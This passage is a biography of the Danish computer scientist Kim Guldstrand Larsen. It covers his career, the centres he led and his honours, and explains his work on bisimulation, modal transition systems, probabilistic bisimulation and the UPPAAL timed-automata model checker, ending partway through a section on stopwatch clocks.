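# Kim Guldstrand Larsen: career and work in formal verification

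## Education, posts and honours

Kim Guldstrand Larsen (born 23 December 1957) is a Danish computer scientist who has held a chair at Aalborg University since 1993. He is known mainly for UPPAAL, a program that checks whether systems with timing constraints behave correctly, which he and colleagues in Aalborg and Uppsala have developed since 1995. He has also worked on the theory behind such tools, and for more than twenty years he has run research centres that bring university methods to engineers in industry.

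The wider field is called formal methods, and it uses mathematical techniques to describe computer systems and prove what they can and cannot do. An ordinary test checks a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every behaviour of a model of the program. Whether the proof holds for the program itself depends on how accurately the model represents it.

Many of these models are labelled transition systems, which consist of states and steps between them, each labelled with an action. A car park barrier, for example, can be modelled with three states: closed, open and clear, and open with a car underneath. A "ticket" step leads from closed to open and clear. An "enter" step puts a car under the arm, a "leave" step takes it away, and a "lower" step leads from open and clear back to closed. The owner wants the arm never to come down on a car. Model checking, which automatically searches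 all behaviours of a model to decide whether a stated property holds, confirms that this holds here, because the only "lower" step starts from a state with no car underneath. If the sensor can fail, so that the arm may also drop while a car is there, the search finds the sequence "ticket", "enter", "lower", which shows an engineer how the accident happens.

Real designs combine many small machines, and the number of combined states multiplies with each one. Ten barriers with three states each, all moving independently, already have 59,049 combined states. According to Aalborg University's *Computer Science Research Evaluation 2001–2005* (2006), Larsen led the Aalborg side of a collaboration with the Technical University of Denmark and the software firm Baan VisualSTATE that verified a design of more than 1,400 concurrent state machines in under an hour on a standard PC. Even with only two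 states per machine, that design would have over 10^421 combinations, too many to check one by one. The partners' method searched backwards from the states in question and added other machines only when needed. They patented it, and the firm built it into its commercial tool.

The barrier is also a very small cyber-physical system, meaning software and hardware that together control a physical process. Aalborg University's description of one of Larsen's centres gives larger examples, including interacting medical devices, energy management in houses, and solar cells in the power grid. The time and energy that each step takes matter in such systems, but a plain transition system does not represent them. Larsen has spent much of his career on models that include these quantities.

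### From Aalborg to Edinburgh and back

Aalborg University opened in 1974 and began teaching computer science two years later, as a minor subject alongside mathematics. Larsen received his cand.scient. degree, the Danish equivalent of a master's, there in 1982. The 2006 evaluation lists his subject as mathematics, while his own biography on the university's website lists mathematics and computer science. The difference matters little because the two subjects shared a department until 1995.

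He spent his first doctoral year, 1982–83, at Carnegie Mellon University under the logician Dana Scott. He then moved to Edinburgh to work with Robin Milner, a founder of the mathematical theory of communicating processes. He received his PhD in 1986 for a thesis on when two processes count as the same within a given context.

By then he was already back in Aalborg, where he had become an assistant professor in 1985. The department was tiny. It had eight academic staff in 1990 and had appointed its first full professor only in 1987. Larsen was associate professor from 1986 to 1989, senior researcher until 1992, associate professor again for a year, and full professor from 1993. (His own biography dates the associate professorship "1996-93", an obvious slip for 1986 that has found its way into other lists of his posts.)

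Larsen has remained based in Aalborg while holding visiting and part-time posts elsewhere. According to Academia Europaea's *Kim Guldstrand Larsen*, he spent half a year at SICS, the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, in 1990 and another half-year at Uppsala University in 1995, the year his work on UPPAAL began. In 2006, 2008 and 2011 he spent a month each time at the specification and verification laboratory of the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, outside Paris. From 2016 to 2020 he held an International Chair at INRIA, the French national institute for computing research.

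The dates of his part-time industrial professorship at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, are less certain. The 2006 evaluation gives 2000–02, and Academia Europaea gives 2001–2008. Larsen's own biography gives 2000–2007 in its opening paragraph and 2001–2008 in its employment list. The 2006 evaluation is the earliest of these sources, and its compilers would presumably have left the end date open if he had still held the post. His collaboration with Twente, at least, continued after 2002, as he and his Aalborg colleague Brian Nielsen led a joint project with the university on testing real-time systems from November 2002 to November 2005.

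### Centres and networks

Larsen's first directorship began in 1998, when he became head of the Aalborg section of BRICS, a centre for basic research in computer science that the Danish National Research Foundation had funded since 1993. Mogens Nielsen of Aarhus University directed the whole centre, and Aalborg accounted for about a quarter of it. Some of the centre's funding went into UPPAAL.

Aalborg University set up CISS, the Center for Embedded Software Systems, to strengthen industry's competence in embedded software, as well as research and teaching in the field. Embedded software is software built into a product, such as a thermostat or a phone. The centre opened in September 2002 with Larsen as director. The Danish science ministry, the County of Northern Jutland and the City of Aalborg paid for it, and the departments of computer science, control engineering and communication technology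 took part. Within about three years, CISS had started 20 joint projects with companies and 12 industrial PhDs.

The projects were often modest. In one, worth about DKK 150,000, Larsen and colleagues tried an automatic testing tool on a Danfoss thermostat. They found that the product's specification was unclear on minor points, and testing the thermostat strained the tool. In another, with IAR Systems, they worked out how to generate tests automatically from a design model, and IAR Systems finished the prototype and released it in its commercial product. These results were small, but they were the kind the funders had asked for.

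Larsen's research group acknowledged the drawbacks of this arrangement in the 2006 evaluation. As director he no longer taught, his deputy Arne Skou taught half the normal load, and two other senior colleagues were on leave. The group described itself as understaffed and worried about recruiting students who did not meet its senior members early in their studies. It also expected most future grants to require industrial partners, and wanted a way to keep part of the money for basic research.

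The next large project, the Danish Network for Intelligent Embedded Systems (DaNES), did have industrial partners. It ran from April 2007 to March 2011 and brought together six companies and three universities. It aimed to create a development process in which engineers build embedded systems from models and reusable components, and the partners hoped for new products in fields such as climate control in stables, insulin treatment and space software. Aalborg University's project record gives the budget as DKK 60 million, including DKK 17 million from the Danish Advanced Technology Foundation. The record lists Larsen only as a participant, but his own biography names him as director, as does *Kim Guldstrand Larsen*, a portrait by ENS Paris-Saclay, the present name of the school he had visited in Cachan.

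From 2009, Larsen directed InfinIT, a network that brought companies and researchers together but had no research programme of its own in the usual sense. It organised special interest groups, strategic workshops and short projects to transfer knowledge, on subjects from embedded systems to the future of the internet. The Council for Technology and Innovation, a Danish public funder, financed it. Its closing date is uncertain. Aalborg University's project record, *innovation network for it*, gives July 2018, while other accounts list Larsen as director until 2020.

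Larsen returned to basic research with IDEA4CPS, a Danish-Chinese centre for the foundations of cyber-physical systems. It grew out of a joint programme of the Danish National Research Foundation and the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which set up ten centres between 2008 and 2011 in cancer research, nanotechnology, renewable energy and information technology. The Danish National Research Foundation's *Danish-Chinese research centers* names Larsen as the Danish leader and Huibiao Zhu of East China Normal University in Shanghai as the Chinese leader. The centre opened on 1 June 2011, according to Aalborg University's *Inauguration of IDEA4CPS*.

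According to IDEA4CPS, the Chinese groups had mainly modelled and tested the service layers of networked systems, while the Danish groups had verified the underlying platforms and protocols. Both sides had a background in process algebra, the style of mathematics Larsen had learned in Edinburgh, which describes a system by equations over its possible actions. They wanted to combine their work into a single theory that would also cover time, energy and security. IDEA4CPS announced that both foundations had extended the funding for a second period, from 2014 to 2017, which Larsen took as a sign that combining the groups' strengths had worked.

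DiCyPS, the Center for Data-Intensive Cyber-Physical Systems, was the largest of these projects. DiCyPS's *Partnere* names Larsen as director, leading a group of researchers with expertise ranging from embedded software to large databases and usability. The centre formally began in January 2015 and held its opening on 19 June. It worked on traffic and energy, and Aalborg University's *Opening of DiCyPS* (2015) lists the city of Aalborg and the Region of Northern Jutland among the centre's partners. Innovation Fund Denmark contributed DKK 32.5 million of the DKK 75 million budget. The centre planned to build a test laboratory and prototypes, and through them an infrastructure for handling data from connected vehicles, houses and power grids. The project record gives the end of 2020 as its closing date, while Larsen's biography gives 2021.

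### Conferences, councils and China

Computer scientists publish many of their main results at conferences, so founding one is a way of shaping a field. TACAS (Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems) is a leading venue for work on verification tools. It meets as part of ETAPS, a larger group of European conferences on the theory and practice of software. *Kim G. Larsen*, a speaker's biography for CONFEST, a 2026 gathering of conferences on concurrency, lists him as a founding member of both. *Kim Guldstrand Larsen*, a biography carried by Academia Europaea in 2012, lists him as a member of the ETAPS steering committee and one of the original initiators of TACAS, CONCUR (on the theory of concurrent processes) and FORMATS (on timed systems). ENS Paris-Saclay also describes him as a co-founder of TACAS. His part in TACAS therefore looks secure, while the founding role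 in ETAPS appears only in the later biography. All of these accounts probably go back to Larsen himself.

He also helped to allocate Danish research funding as a member of the Danish Natural Science Research Council from 1991 to 1997 and of the board of the Danish Independent Research Councils, which he joined in January 2008. Around the same time he was Denmark's national expert for the European Union's research programme in information and communication technology. He became vice-chairman of the Danish Academy of Technical Sciences' group for electronics and information systems in 2011, and in 2014 he joined the academy's panel of "digital wise men", which takes positions on digital policy. He administered Aalborg's PhD programme in computer science and engineering from 1996 to 2003, and by about 2018 he had supervised more than 21 doctoral students who completed their degrees.

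Larsen's ties with China continued after the funding period of IDEA4CPS ended. In 2018 he became a distinguished professor at Northeastern University in China and received the status of Foreign Expert of China.

### Posts in 2026

Larsen's archived homepage is out of date and still lists him as director of InfinIT and DiCyPS, although both roles had ended by 2021.

Larsen has held his main post, professor of computer science at Aalborg, since 1993, and CONFEST's 2026 biography still lists him in it. The university's CISS listing places him in both CISS and the department's section for distributed, embedded and intelligent systems. He was still heading CISS in 2023, but the current listing does not give him the title of director, so it is unclear whether he heads the centre today.

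Larsen's current profile at Aalborg University gives more information about projects, several of which concern quantum computing. He is principal investigator of EQuaL, which runs from December 2024 to December 2027 and develops ways to check whether two quantum circuits are equivalent. He is also principal investigator of ODAQS, a project on automating the design of quantum software that began in May 2026 and lasts just over three years. He is a co-investigator in Classique, a centre that the Danish National Research Foundation funds until January 2031 to study classical communication in an age of quantum technology. The remaining projects concern water. He is one of several principal investigators in AAU Water, which started in 2024, and in SWiM, a five-year project from January 2026 on water-based cooling for very large cities.

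### Honours

Several of Larsen's awards are for particular pieces of work, including an honorary doctorate from Uppsala (1999), the CAV Award (2013) and the CONCUR Test-of-Time Award (2022). Other honours are for his career as a whole. His two largest personal grants, from the European Research Council (2015) and the Villum Foundation (2021), funded new research.

Larsen was elected to the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters in 2000, the Danish Academy of Technical Sciences in 2003, and Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars, in 2012. He calls himself an "honorary" member of Academia Europaea in his own biography, and CONFEST repeats the word. The academy's entry for him, which is probably more reliable, lists him as an ordinary member in its informatics section.

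In 2005 the data company Thomson Scientific gave Larsen its Danish Citation Laureates Award as the most cited Danish computer scientist of the years 1990 to 2004. Citation counts are a fair measure of influence within a field, but a weaker measure of whether the research improved anyone's software.

ENS Cachan made Larsen an honorary doctor in 2007. Aalborg University's profile dates the award to 27 November and attributes it to his contributions to the verification of embedded systems. ENS Cachan's own portrait describes him as one of the most active specialists of the previous twenty years in modelling and verifying real-time systems, and as a champion of formal approaches to complex critical systems with a strong emphasis on transfer to industry. He also became a Knight of the Order of the Dannebrog, a Danish royal order of chivalry, in 2007. His biographies give no reason for the knighthood.

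Larsen received the Grundfos Prize on 5 October 2016. The foundation named after Poul Due Jensen, founder of the pump manufacturer Grundfos, has awarded it since 2001 for research in engineering and science that is of use to society. LASSO (2016), the news page of Larsen's own European project, reports that he received it for his research on cyber-physical systems and for turning major theoretical results into solutions that industry could use. He said he was driven by the question "How can I show that it functions correctly in any imaginable case". The prize came with DKK 1 million, a quarter of it for his personal use and the rest for research in his field. Larsen said he was especially happy that there were no strict requirements for how to spend it.

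## Early theory: when two processes count as the same

Robin Milner's group in Edinburgh described a system and its specification in the same language, the specification as a simple process and the system as a complicated one. Proving the system correct meant proving the two equivalent. Larsen's early work concerns which equivalence to use and how to prove it without examining a large system all at once.

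The language was CCS, Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems. The expression a.P performs the action a and then continues as P. The expression P + Q continues as either P or Q, P | Q runs both side by side, and 0 does nothing. Authors usually drop a final 0, so a.b means "a, then b, then stop". Each expression is a state in a labelled transition system.

### Bisimulation

Two processes can behave differently even when they can perform the same action sequences, so the obvious way to compare them, listing those sequences, is too crude. The processes a.b and a.b + a have the same sequences: nothing, a alone, and a followed by b. After a, a.b can always perform b, but a.b + a sometimes gets stuck, and a user waiting for b would notice.

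Bisimulation compares the states as well. A relation B between states is a bisimulation if every pair (s, t) in B meets two conditions for every action a:

- if s has an a-step to s′, then t has an a-step to some t′ with (s′, t′) in B;
- if t has an a-step to t′, then s has an a-step to some s′ with (s′, t′) in B.

Two processes are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains them as a pair.

No bisimulation contains the pair (a.(b + c), a.b). The left process can take an a-step to b + c, and the right process can match it only by moving to b, so the bisimulation would also have to contain (b + c, b). But b + c can perform c and b cannot. The same method separates a.b + a from a.b. The first process can take an a-step to 0, and the second can match it only by moving to b, which can then take a step that 0 cannot.

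Milner's school wanted an equivalence that still holds when processes are combined into larger systems. If P and Q are equivalent, then P | R and Q | R should be too, and so should any two systems that differ only in that one has P where the other has Q. An equivalence with this property is called a congruence, and it allows equal terms to replace each other in any context (Boreale and Sangiorgi 1998). An engineer can then prove a complicated component equivalent to a small specification, substitute the specification, and analyse a much smaller system.

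Bisimilarity is a congruence in CCS. Practical proofs usually need a looser version, observation equivalence, which ignores internal steps such as messages between two parts of the same system. Parallel composition preserves this equivalence, but choice does not. For example, the process b is observationally equivalent to an internal step followed by b. If c is added as an alternative to each, the results are not equivalent, because the internal step can silently remove the option of c.

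### Equivalence within an environment

A congruence requires two components to match in every context, including contexts in which neither will ever be used. In his doctoral thesis, *Context-Dependent Bisimulation between Processes* (1986), Larsen proposed adding information about the context to the equivalence.

He represented that information as an environment, which is also a state in a labelled transition system. A step from E to E′ labelled a means that E permits the action a and then becomes E′. A relative bisimulation is a family of relations, with one relation B(E) for each environment E. Whenever (P, Q) is in B(E) and E permits an a-step to E′, two conditions apply:

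- if P has an a-step to P′, then Q has an a-step to some Q′ with (P′, Q′) in B(E′);
- if Q has an a-step to Q′, then P has an a-step to some P′ with (P′, Q′) in B(E′).

P and Q are equivalent relative to E if (P, Q) is in B(E) for some such family. Each process must match only those steps of the other that E permits, and after each such step the comparison continues relative to the new environment. If the environment always permits every action, this equivalence is ordinary bisimulation.

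Let E permit a and b at any time, never permit c, and never change. Let B(E) contain three pairs: (a.(b + c), a.b), (b + c, b) and (0, 0). In the first pair, both processes can perform a, which leads to the second pair. There, both can perform b, which leads to the third. The left process could also perform c, but E does not permit it, so the right process does not have to match it. All the conditions hold, so a.(b + c) and a.b are equivalent relative to E.

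The main theorem of this theory orders environments by how many processes they can tell apart. An environment F simulates an environment E if F can match every step of E and keep matching from the states they reach. Bisimulation also requires E to match F's steps. If F simulates E, any two processes equivalent relative to F are also equivalent relative to E. Larsen also proved the converse, provided that each environment has finitely many next states per action and that there are enough processes to compare. *Bisimilarity and Simulatability of Processes Parameterized by Join Interactions* (Grabmayer and Murgia, 2025) reports that Larsen wrote that he found the proof of the converse only after an intensive search of several months.

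The theorem is useful because real neighbours create complicated environments. In CCS, two processes communicate when one performs an action a and the other performs its partner ā. Suppose a.(b + c) can act only by communicating with a neighbour that performs ā and then b̄. The neighbour permits a and then b, but never c, so an engineer may replace a.(b + c) with a.b. For larger systems, Larsen gave rules that compute a component's environment, which reduce a question about the whole system to a question about that component. If the outside world permits an action b, and the rest of the system produces b by taking an action a from the component, then the component's environment permits a. The computed environment may be unwieldy, but one can replace it with any simpler environment that simulates it.

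Observation equivalence carries the restriction that the rest of the system must neither prevent nor detect the component's internal steps. Parallel composition meets this condition, but choice does not.

Larsen also extended the existing proof systems for bisimulation to the relative version. He wrote and verified a program in the logic programming language PROLOG to construct bisimulations between CCS expressions, an early sign of his interest in tools.

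### The protocol proof with Milner

Larsen and Milner tried the method on the alternating bit protocol, a standard example in the field. They presented the proof in a 1987 conference paper, *Verifying a Protocol Using Relativized Bisimulation*, and gave a full account in *A Compositional Protocol Verification Using Relativized Bisimulation* (1992).

The protocol sends messages over a line that may lose or duplicate them. The sender attaches a bit, 0 or 1, to each message and keeps sending until an acknowledgement with the same bit comes back over a second, equally unreliable line. The sender then flips the bit for the next message. The receiver delivers a message when it sees a new bit, and repeats its acknowledgement until the bit changes again. The whole system should behave like a buffer with room for one message, alternately accepting and delivering.

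Larsen and Milner first proved this directly. The lines can hold any number of messages, but they never hold a sequence in which the bit changes more than once. A bisimulation in four parts covers every reachable state. The proof fits on a page, but it treats the whole system at once, and the number of cases would grow very quickly for a larger system.

They then cut the system in two. The sender half contained the sender and the acknowledgement line, and the receiver half contained the message line and the receiver. Taken alone, each half behaves in very complicated ways, because its line might carry any mixture of bits. The other half rules most of this out. The receiver half, for instance, acknowledges only the old bit until the sender has sent the new one. The proof has five steps:

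1. Find a small specification that is equivalent to the sender half relative to a simple environment.
2. Show that this environment permits everything that the real receiver half permits.
3. Find a simple environment that permits everything that the small sender specification permits.
4. Find a small specification that is equivalent to the receiver half relative to that environment.
5. Show that the two small specifications together are equivalent to the one-message buffer.

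Each half behaves well only because of the other, so the argument could easily have become circular. Larsen and Milner avoided this by replacing the sender half with its specification in steps 1 and 2 before they analysed the receiver half. The sender half has infinitely many states because its line has no limit, and the replacement also reduced these to finitely many.

Larsen and Milner acknowledged that splitting the proof saved no effort and might have increased it, but they expected the approach to help with larger systems. They also left out message contents and the time-outs that trigger resending. Under observation equivalence, the protocol still counts as correct even if the lines can lose every copy of a message forever.

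### Specifications that leave choices open

Equivalence suits a finished design, but early in a project engineers often know only that a machine must do some things and must never do others, and have not decided the rest. A CCS specification has to settle every one of these choices. In *A modal process logic*, Larsen and Thomsen (1988) introduced a formalism that can leave them open while still letting engineers break the problem of a combined system's correctness into simpler problems about its components.

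Their models, modal transition systems, have must-steps, which an implementation has to offer, and may-steps, which it is allowed to offer. It can omit any may-step that isn't also a must-step. Every must-step is a may-step, since requiring a forbidden step would make no sense. This rule ensures that every modal transition system has at least one implementation.

Designers move from a loose specification towards a finished product by refinement. A specification S refines a specification T if some relation contains their starting states and every pair (s, t) in it meets two conditions for every action a:

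- if s has a may-step a to s′, then t has a may-step a to some t′ with (s′, t′) in the relation;
- if t has a must-step a to t′, then s has a must-step a to some s′ with (s′, t′) in the relation.

The first condition stops S from adding anything T forbids, and the second stops S from dropping anything T requires. In a finished implementation, every step is a must-step. If T also has only must-steps, refinement is the same as bisimulation.

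Consider a vending machine with two states, idle and paid. From idle it must accept a coin and move to paid. From paid it must be able to serve coffee and may be able to serve tea, and either drink takes it back to idle. A machine that accepts a coin and serves only coffee is a valid implementation. The specification permits each of its steps, and the machine offers both required steps, coin and coffee. A machine that serves only tea is invalid. It does nothing forbidden, but after a coin it lacks the required coffee step. (A machine that serves coffee and soup fails for the opposite reason, as soup is not among the may-steps.)

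If S refines T, every implementation of S is also an implementation of T. The converse can fail, which is a known gap in refinement. For example, let S specify a machine that may accept a coin and then may serve coffee. Let T have two may-steps for the coin, one leading to a state that must serve coffee and the other to a state that serves nothing. Once a real machine has taken a coin, it either serves coffee or does not, so every implementation of S also implements T. Yet S does not refine T, because the state S reaches after the coin, where coffee is optional, matches neither of the two states in T.

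The gap closes when T is deterministic, meaning that no state has two steps with the same label. For the general case, Larsen and three colleagues proved in 2009 that deciding whether all implementations of one specification also implement another is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Checking refinement takes polynomial time, and a positive answer is reliable. For a nondeterministic specification, however, the check may fail even though every implementation of the first specification also implements the second.

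### Processes with probabilities

Ordinary bisimulation considers only what is possible, so it does not distinguish a machine that fails half the time from one that fails once in a million uses. Larsen and Arne Skou, later his deputy at CISS, added probabilities. They published the theory in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)* (1989) and then in a 1991 journal article.

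In their models, a state either refuses an action or moves to a next state at random, with fixed probabilities. An equivalence relation on the states is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two related states refuse the same actions and, for each action they accept, have the same total probability of moving into each equivalence class. For example, a state that moves to each of two equivalent states with probability 1/4 can match a state that moves to a single state in the same class with probability 1/2.

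Two processes, P and Q, both accept a. With probability 1/2, P then reaches a state that offers b, and otherwise it reaches a dead end. Q does the same with probability 1/3. Ordinary bisimulation equates them because both are a.b + a when the probabilities are ignored. They differ once the probabilities are included, because after a they have different probabilities of reaching the class of states that offer b.

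An observer who cannot look inside the machines can still find this out by repeated testing. The observer presses a, tries b, records the result, then resets the machine and repeats. In 600 runs, P will accept b about 300 times and Q about 200 times, with a standard deviation of about 12 for each. An observer who concludes that the machine is P whenever the count is above 250 will be wrong less than once in 10,000 such experiments.

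Larsen and Skou proved that tests of this kind separate any two states that are not probabilistically bisimilar. Their tests also let the observer copy the machine in the middle of a run and try different actions on each copy. The theorem needs a minimal probability assumption: every possible step must have a probability of at least some fixed number above zero. If that number is 1/100, an observer who repeats an action 459 times has a better than 99% chance of seeing any particular next state at least once. Without such a bound, no number of repetitions would be enough for all cases.

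Some theorists found an observer with these powers unrealistic, since copying a running machine is rarely possible outside a simulation. The theorem is still valuable because it connects an abstract definition to something measurable in principle.

The models allow only one set of probabilities for each action in a state, which limits what they can describe. Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti, in *Revisiting Bisimilarity and its Modal Logic for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes*, call these processes without internal nondeterminism. Larsen and Skou had also characterised their equivalence by a logic with formulas such as "after a, b is possible with probability at least 0.4", which is true of P and false of Q. When Bernardo and colleagues applied the logic to processes that mix free choice with probability, they found two ways to interpret it, and each led to a new equivalence.

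Other researchers extended the testing result. In *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, Deng and Feng credit Franck van Breugel and colleagues with a version for continuous state spaces, whose proof uses advanced topology. Deng and Feng gave an elementary proof for finite systems.

### Later uses

All three ideas reached a wide audience. In Academia Europaea's 2012 list of Larsen's publications, the 1991 article with Skou has 912 citations and is the tenth most cited paper in its journal, *Information and Computation*. The same list places the 1988 paper with Thomsen among the 15 most cited at its conference. Researchers have used modal transition systems to build theories of component interfaces and have extended them to time, cost and probability. Probabilistic bisimulation helps with the explosion of states because a tool can merge equivalent states and check the smaller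 model.

The thesis has received less attention, but theorists still work on it. Grabmayer and Murgia report that relative bisimulation has become useful for measuring how far apart two programs are in a given context. They also studied a simpler definition that Larsen had mentioned but set aside because it lacked some of the properties he could prove for his own. It joins each process to the environment, so that the process and the environment must take every step together, and compares the two joined processes by ordinary bisimulation.

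The two definitions agree for deterministic environments but not in general. They disagree, for example, on the processes a.b and a.b + a in the environment a.b + a. Joined to this environment, both processes can perform a and then either offer b or stop, so the simpler definition equates them. Larsen's definition compares the processes' moves under the same environment step. When the environment moves by a to the state that permits b, a.b + a can move to 0 but a.b can only move to b, so Larsen's definition distinguishes them. Grabmayer and Murgia argue that the simpler definition suits a scientist who has records of completed interactions but could not control the environment while they took place.

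Larsen has returned to bisimulation in work on quantum computing. A circuit with n quantum bits corresponds to a matrix with 2^n rows and columns, so as n grows, simulating the circuit on an ordinary computer soon takes a great deal of computation. *Forward and Backward Constrained Bisimulations for Quantum Circuits using Decision Diagrams* (2023), which Larsen wrote with Burgholzer, Jiménez-Pastor and others, shrinks the matrix by a method closely related to probabilistic bisimulation. The method projects the whole space of quantum states onto a smaller one, rather than sorting states into classes.

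Their forward version preserves the measurement results the user cares about, but the user can no longer recover the full quantum state. The backward version preserves the full result for a chosen set of inputs. A projection works in one direction exactly when its conjugate transpose (the matrix flipped along its diagonal, with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate) works in the other, so one algorithm computes both.

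For Grover's search algorithm, they proved that the backward version always reduces the matrix to two rows and two columns. With 20 quantum bits, the original matrix has 1,048,576 rows. The reduction is possible because the algorithm stays within a plane spanned by the target item and an even mixture of all the others.

An earlier version of the method needed exponential time and memory to find the reduction, so Burgholzer and colleagues combined it with decision diagrams, which store repeated parts of a vector only once. In their experiments, the combination outperformed either technique alone and sped up simulation by several orders of magnitude. Some quantum states still need diagrams of exponential size. Factorisation also remains hard because the size of the reduced matrix equals the number that the quantum algorithm is meant to find, which can be almost as large as the number to be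 factored.

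## UPPAAL and the checking of timed systems

CCS describes the order in which steps happen but not how long they take. When Larsen and Milner proved the alternating bit protocol correct, they left out the time-outs that make the sender try again. In many systems, timing matters as much as order. A pacemaker, for example, fails if it gives the right pulse too late. UPPAAL checks models of such systems.

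### Origins in Uppsala and Aalborg

UPPAAL is based on the theory of timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in 1990. These are finite-state models with real-valued clocks, and Alur and Dill showed that a computer can search them completely.

*CAV Award 2013* (2013), an announcement on a process algebra blog, traces UPPAAL to a tool that Wang Yi, Paul Pettersson and Mads Daniels described at a conference in 1994. The tool came from Uppsala and checked communicating real-time systems by constraint solving, working with inequalities between clocks rather than listing individual clock values. Larsen, who spent half of 1995 in Uppsala, brought in his research group at Aalborg, and the two universities have shared the credit since. The name joins the first letters of Uppsala and Aalborg.

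Wang Yi led the Uppsala group and Larsen the Aalborg group, and Pettersson had worked on the tool from the start. Their contributions after 1994 are hard to separate because the three published the main early papers together. The starting date is also slightly unclear. In *UPPAAL in 1995*, Bengtsson, Larsen and colleagues (1996) count two years of development, which probably includes work on the Uppsala tool.

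### Timed automata

A timed automaton has a finite number of locations, connected by edges, and a finite number of clocks that all advance at the same rate. An edge can have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the automaton takes the edge. It can also reset clocks to zero. A location can have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton stays there. An invariant can force the automaton to take an edge, which a guard cannot do, because the automaton may not wait past the moment when the invariant would fail.

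A state consists of a location l and a list v of clock values. From (l, v), the automaton can do two things:

- delay for a time d, which leads to (l, v + d), provided that the invariant of l holds throughout;
- take an edge to a location l′ if v satisfies the guard, which leads to (l′, v′), where v′ is v after the resets and must satisfy the invariant of l′.

A UPPAAL model usually combines several timed automata with integer variables. Two automata can take a step together when one sends on a channel and the other receives on it, just as two processes do in CCS.

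Since the clocks are real-valued, even a small model has infinitely many states, but most of their differences have no effect because guards and invariants compare clocks only with whole numbers. If a model has one clock and never compares it with a number above 5, only 12 cases matter: the six whole values from 0 to 5, the five gaps between them, and everything above 5. With several clocks, the order of their fractional parts matters too, because it determines which clock will reach a whole number next. Two states in the same location whose clock values fall under the same case can match each other's steps, as in a bisimulation that ignores the exact length of delays.

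This makes the search finite, but the number of classes grows exponentially with the number of clocks. UPPAAL therefore works with zones, which are sets of clock values described by bounds on clocks and on differences between clocks. Zones are usually much larger than the classes.

### Computing with zones

Suppose that two clocks, x and y, start at 0 in a location with the invariant x ≤ 5. An edge requires x ≥ 3, resets x and leads back to the same location. The zones develop as follows:

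1. At the start, x = y = 0.
2. After a delay, x and y are still equal and lie between 0 and 5.
3. The guard leaves only the values between 3 and 5.
4. The reset gives x = 0, with y between 3 and 5.
5. After a further delay, x lies between 0 and 5, and y is still between 3 and 5 ahead of x. When x reaches 5, y can have reached 10.

The bounds on the difference are necessary because separate ranges for x and y would allow x = 5 and y = 3, which can never happen.

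UPPAAL stores a zone as a difference bound matrix. Each entry is an upper limit on the clock in its row minus the clock in its column. The constant 0 counts as an extra clock, so that a limit on a single clock has the same form as the others. The zone in step 5 looks like this:

| Row minus column | 0 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| x | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| y | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The −3 in the top row means 0 − y ≤ −3, or y ≥ 3. To let time pass, the program removes the upper limits on x and y and keeps the limits on their difference, which a delay cannot change. It then applies the invariant, which restores the limit of 5 on x. Finally, the program tightens each entry to the strictest limit that the others imply. Here y − x ≤ 5 and x ≤ 5 give y ≤ 10. This is the same calculation as finding the shortest routes between towns on a road map. Once the program has tightened two matrices,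 it can check whether one zone contains the other by comparing the matrices entry by entry.

*UPPAAL in a nutshell* (Larsen, Pettersson and Yi, 1997) describes the search that uses these zones. The search explores pairs, each consisting of a location and a zone. It keeps the pairs still to explore in a list called Waiting and the explored pairs in a list called Passed.

1. Take a pair from Waiting. If it includes a state of the kind the user asked about, answer "yes".
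2. If Passed already has a zone for the same location that contains this one, discard the pair.
3. Otherwise, add the pair to Passed, compute the zones that its edges lead to, and put those that are not empty into Waiting.
4. Repeat until Waiting is empty, then answer "no".

In the example above, this loop would run forever. After the first reset y lies between 3 and 5, after the second between 6 and 10, after the third between 9 and 15, and so on. UPPAAL avoids this by ignoring differences in clock values that cannot affect any guard or invariant. If the model never compares y with a number above 8, the upper limit of 10 has no effect, so the program enlarges the second zone to "y is at least 6". The third zone lies inside it, so the search stops.

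### From a Lego sorter to industrial protocols

UPPAAL at first checked only whether a model could reach certain states, and Larsen and colleagues considered this restriction crucial to its speed. Users could still check whether something always happened before a deadline by adding a small automaton with its own clock. The automaton moved to a location called "bad" if the deadline passed first, and users then checked whether "bad" was reachable.

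One of their examples is a Lego machine that removes red boxes from a conveyor belt. A box moves one position per time unit. A sensor detects its colour between positions 9 and 18, and a piston can hit it between positions 81 and 90. In the first model, the controller waited 63 time units after sensing a red box. UPPAAL found that a red box could reach the end of the belt, and printed the steps. The sensor detected the box at position 9, the controller triggered the piston when the box was at position 72, and the piston had withdrawn by position 73. In the corrected model, the controller waited 72 time units, and UPPAAL verified that no red box could get past.

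Bang & Olufsen knew that a protocol it used to send messages between audio and video components was faulty, but conventional testing had not found the cause. UPPAAL produced the same kind of trace, a sequence of steps leading to the error, and then verified a corrected version. The case is good evidence for the method because testing had already failed, but it is also a favourable one because the engineers knew there was an error to find.

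Other early users applied the tool to designs still in development. UPPAAL proved that a prototype car gearbox controller from the Swedish company Mecel had 46 properties derived from the company's requirements. Another group studied a protocol that is related to the alternating bit protocol but stops retrying after a fixed number of attempts, and showed that it works only with correctly chosen time-outs.

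Deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a given location is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Some models will therefore always be too hard for UPPAAL to check, but better algorithms have greatly extended the range it can handle. The developers ran several versions on the same PC to check Fischer's protocol, which uses timing to stop two processes from using a shared resource at once. With seven processes, version 3.4.6 took 4,706 seconds and version 4.1.2 took 0.3 seconds. The later version could also check twelve processes, in 341 seconds.

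### Clocks that can stop

Ordinary clocks cannot represent a task that a processor interrupts and later resumes. The task's deadline keeps approaching during the interruption, but its working time does not increase. A stopwatch can measure the working time because it advances at rate 1 in some locations and stops in others.

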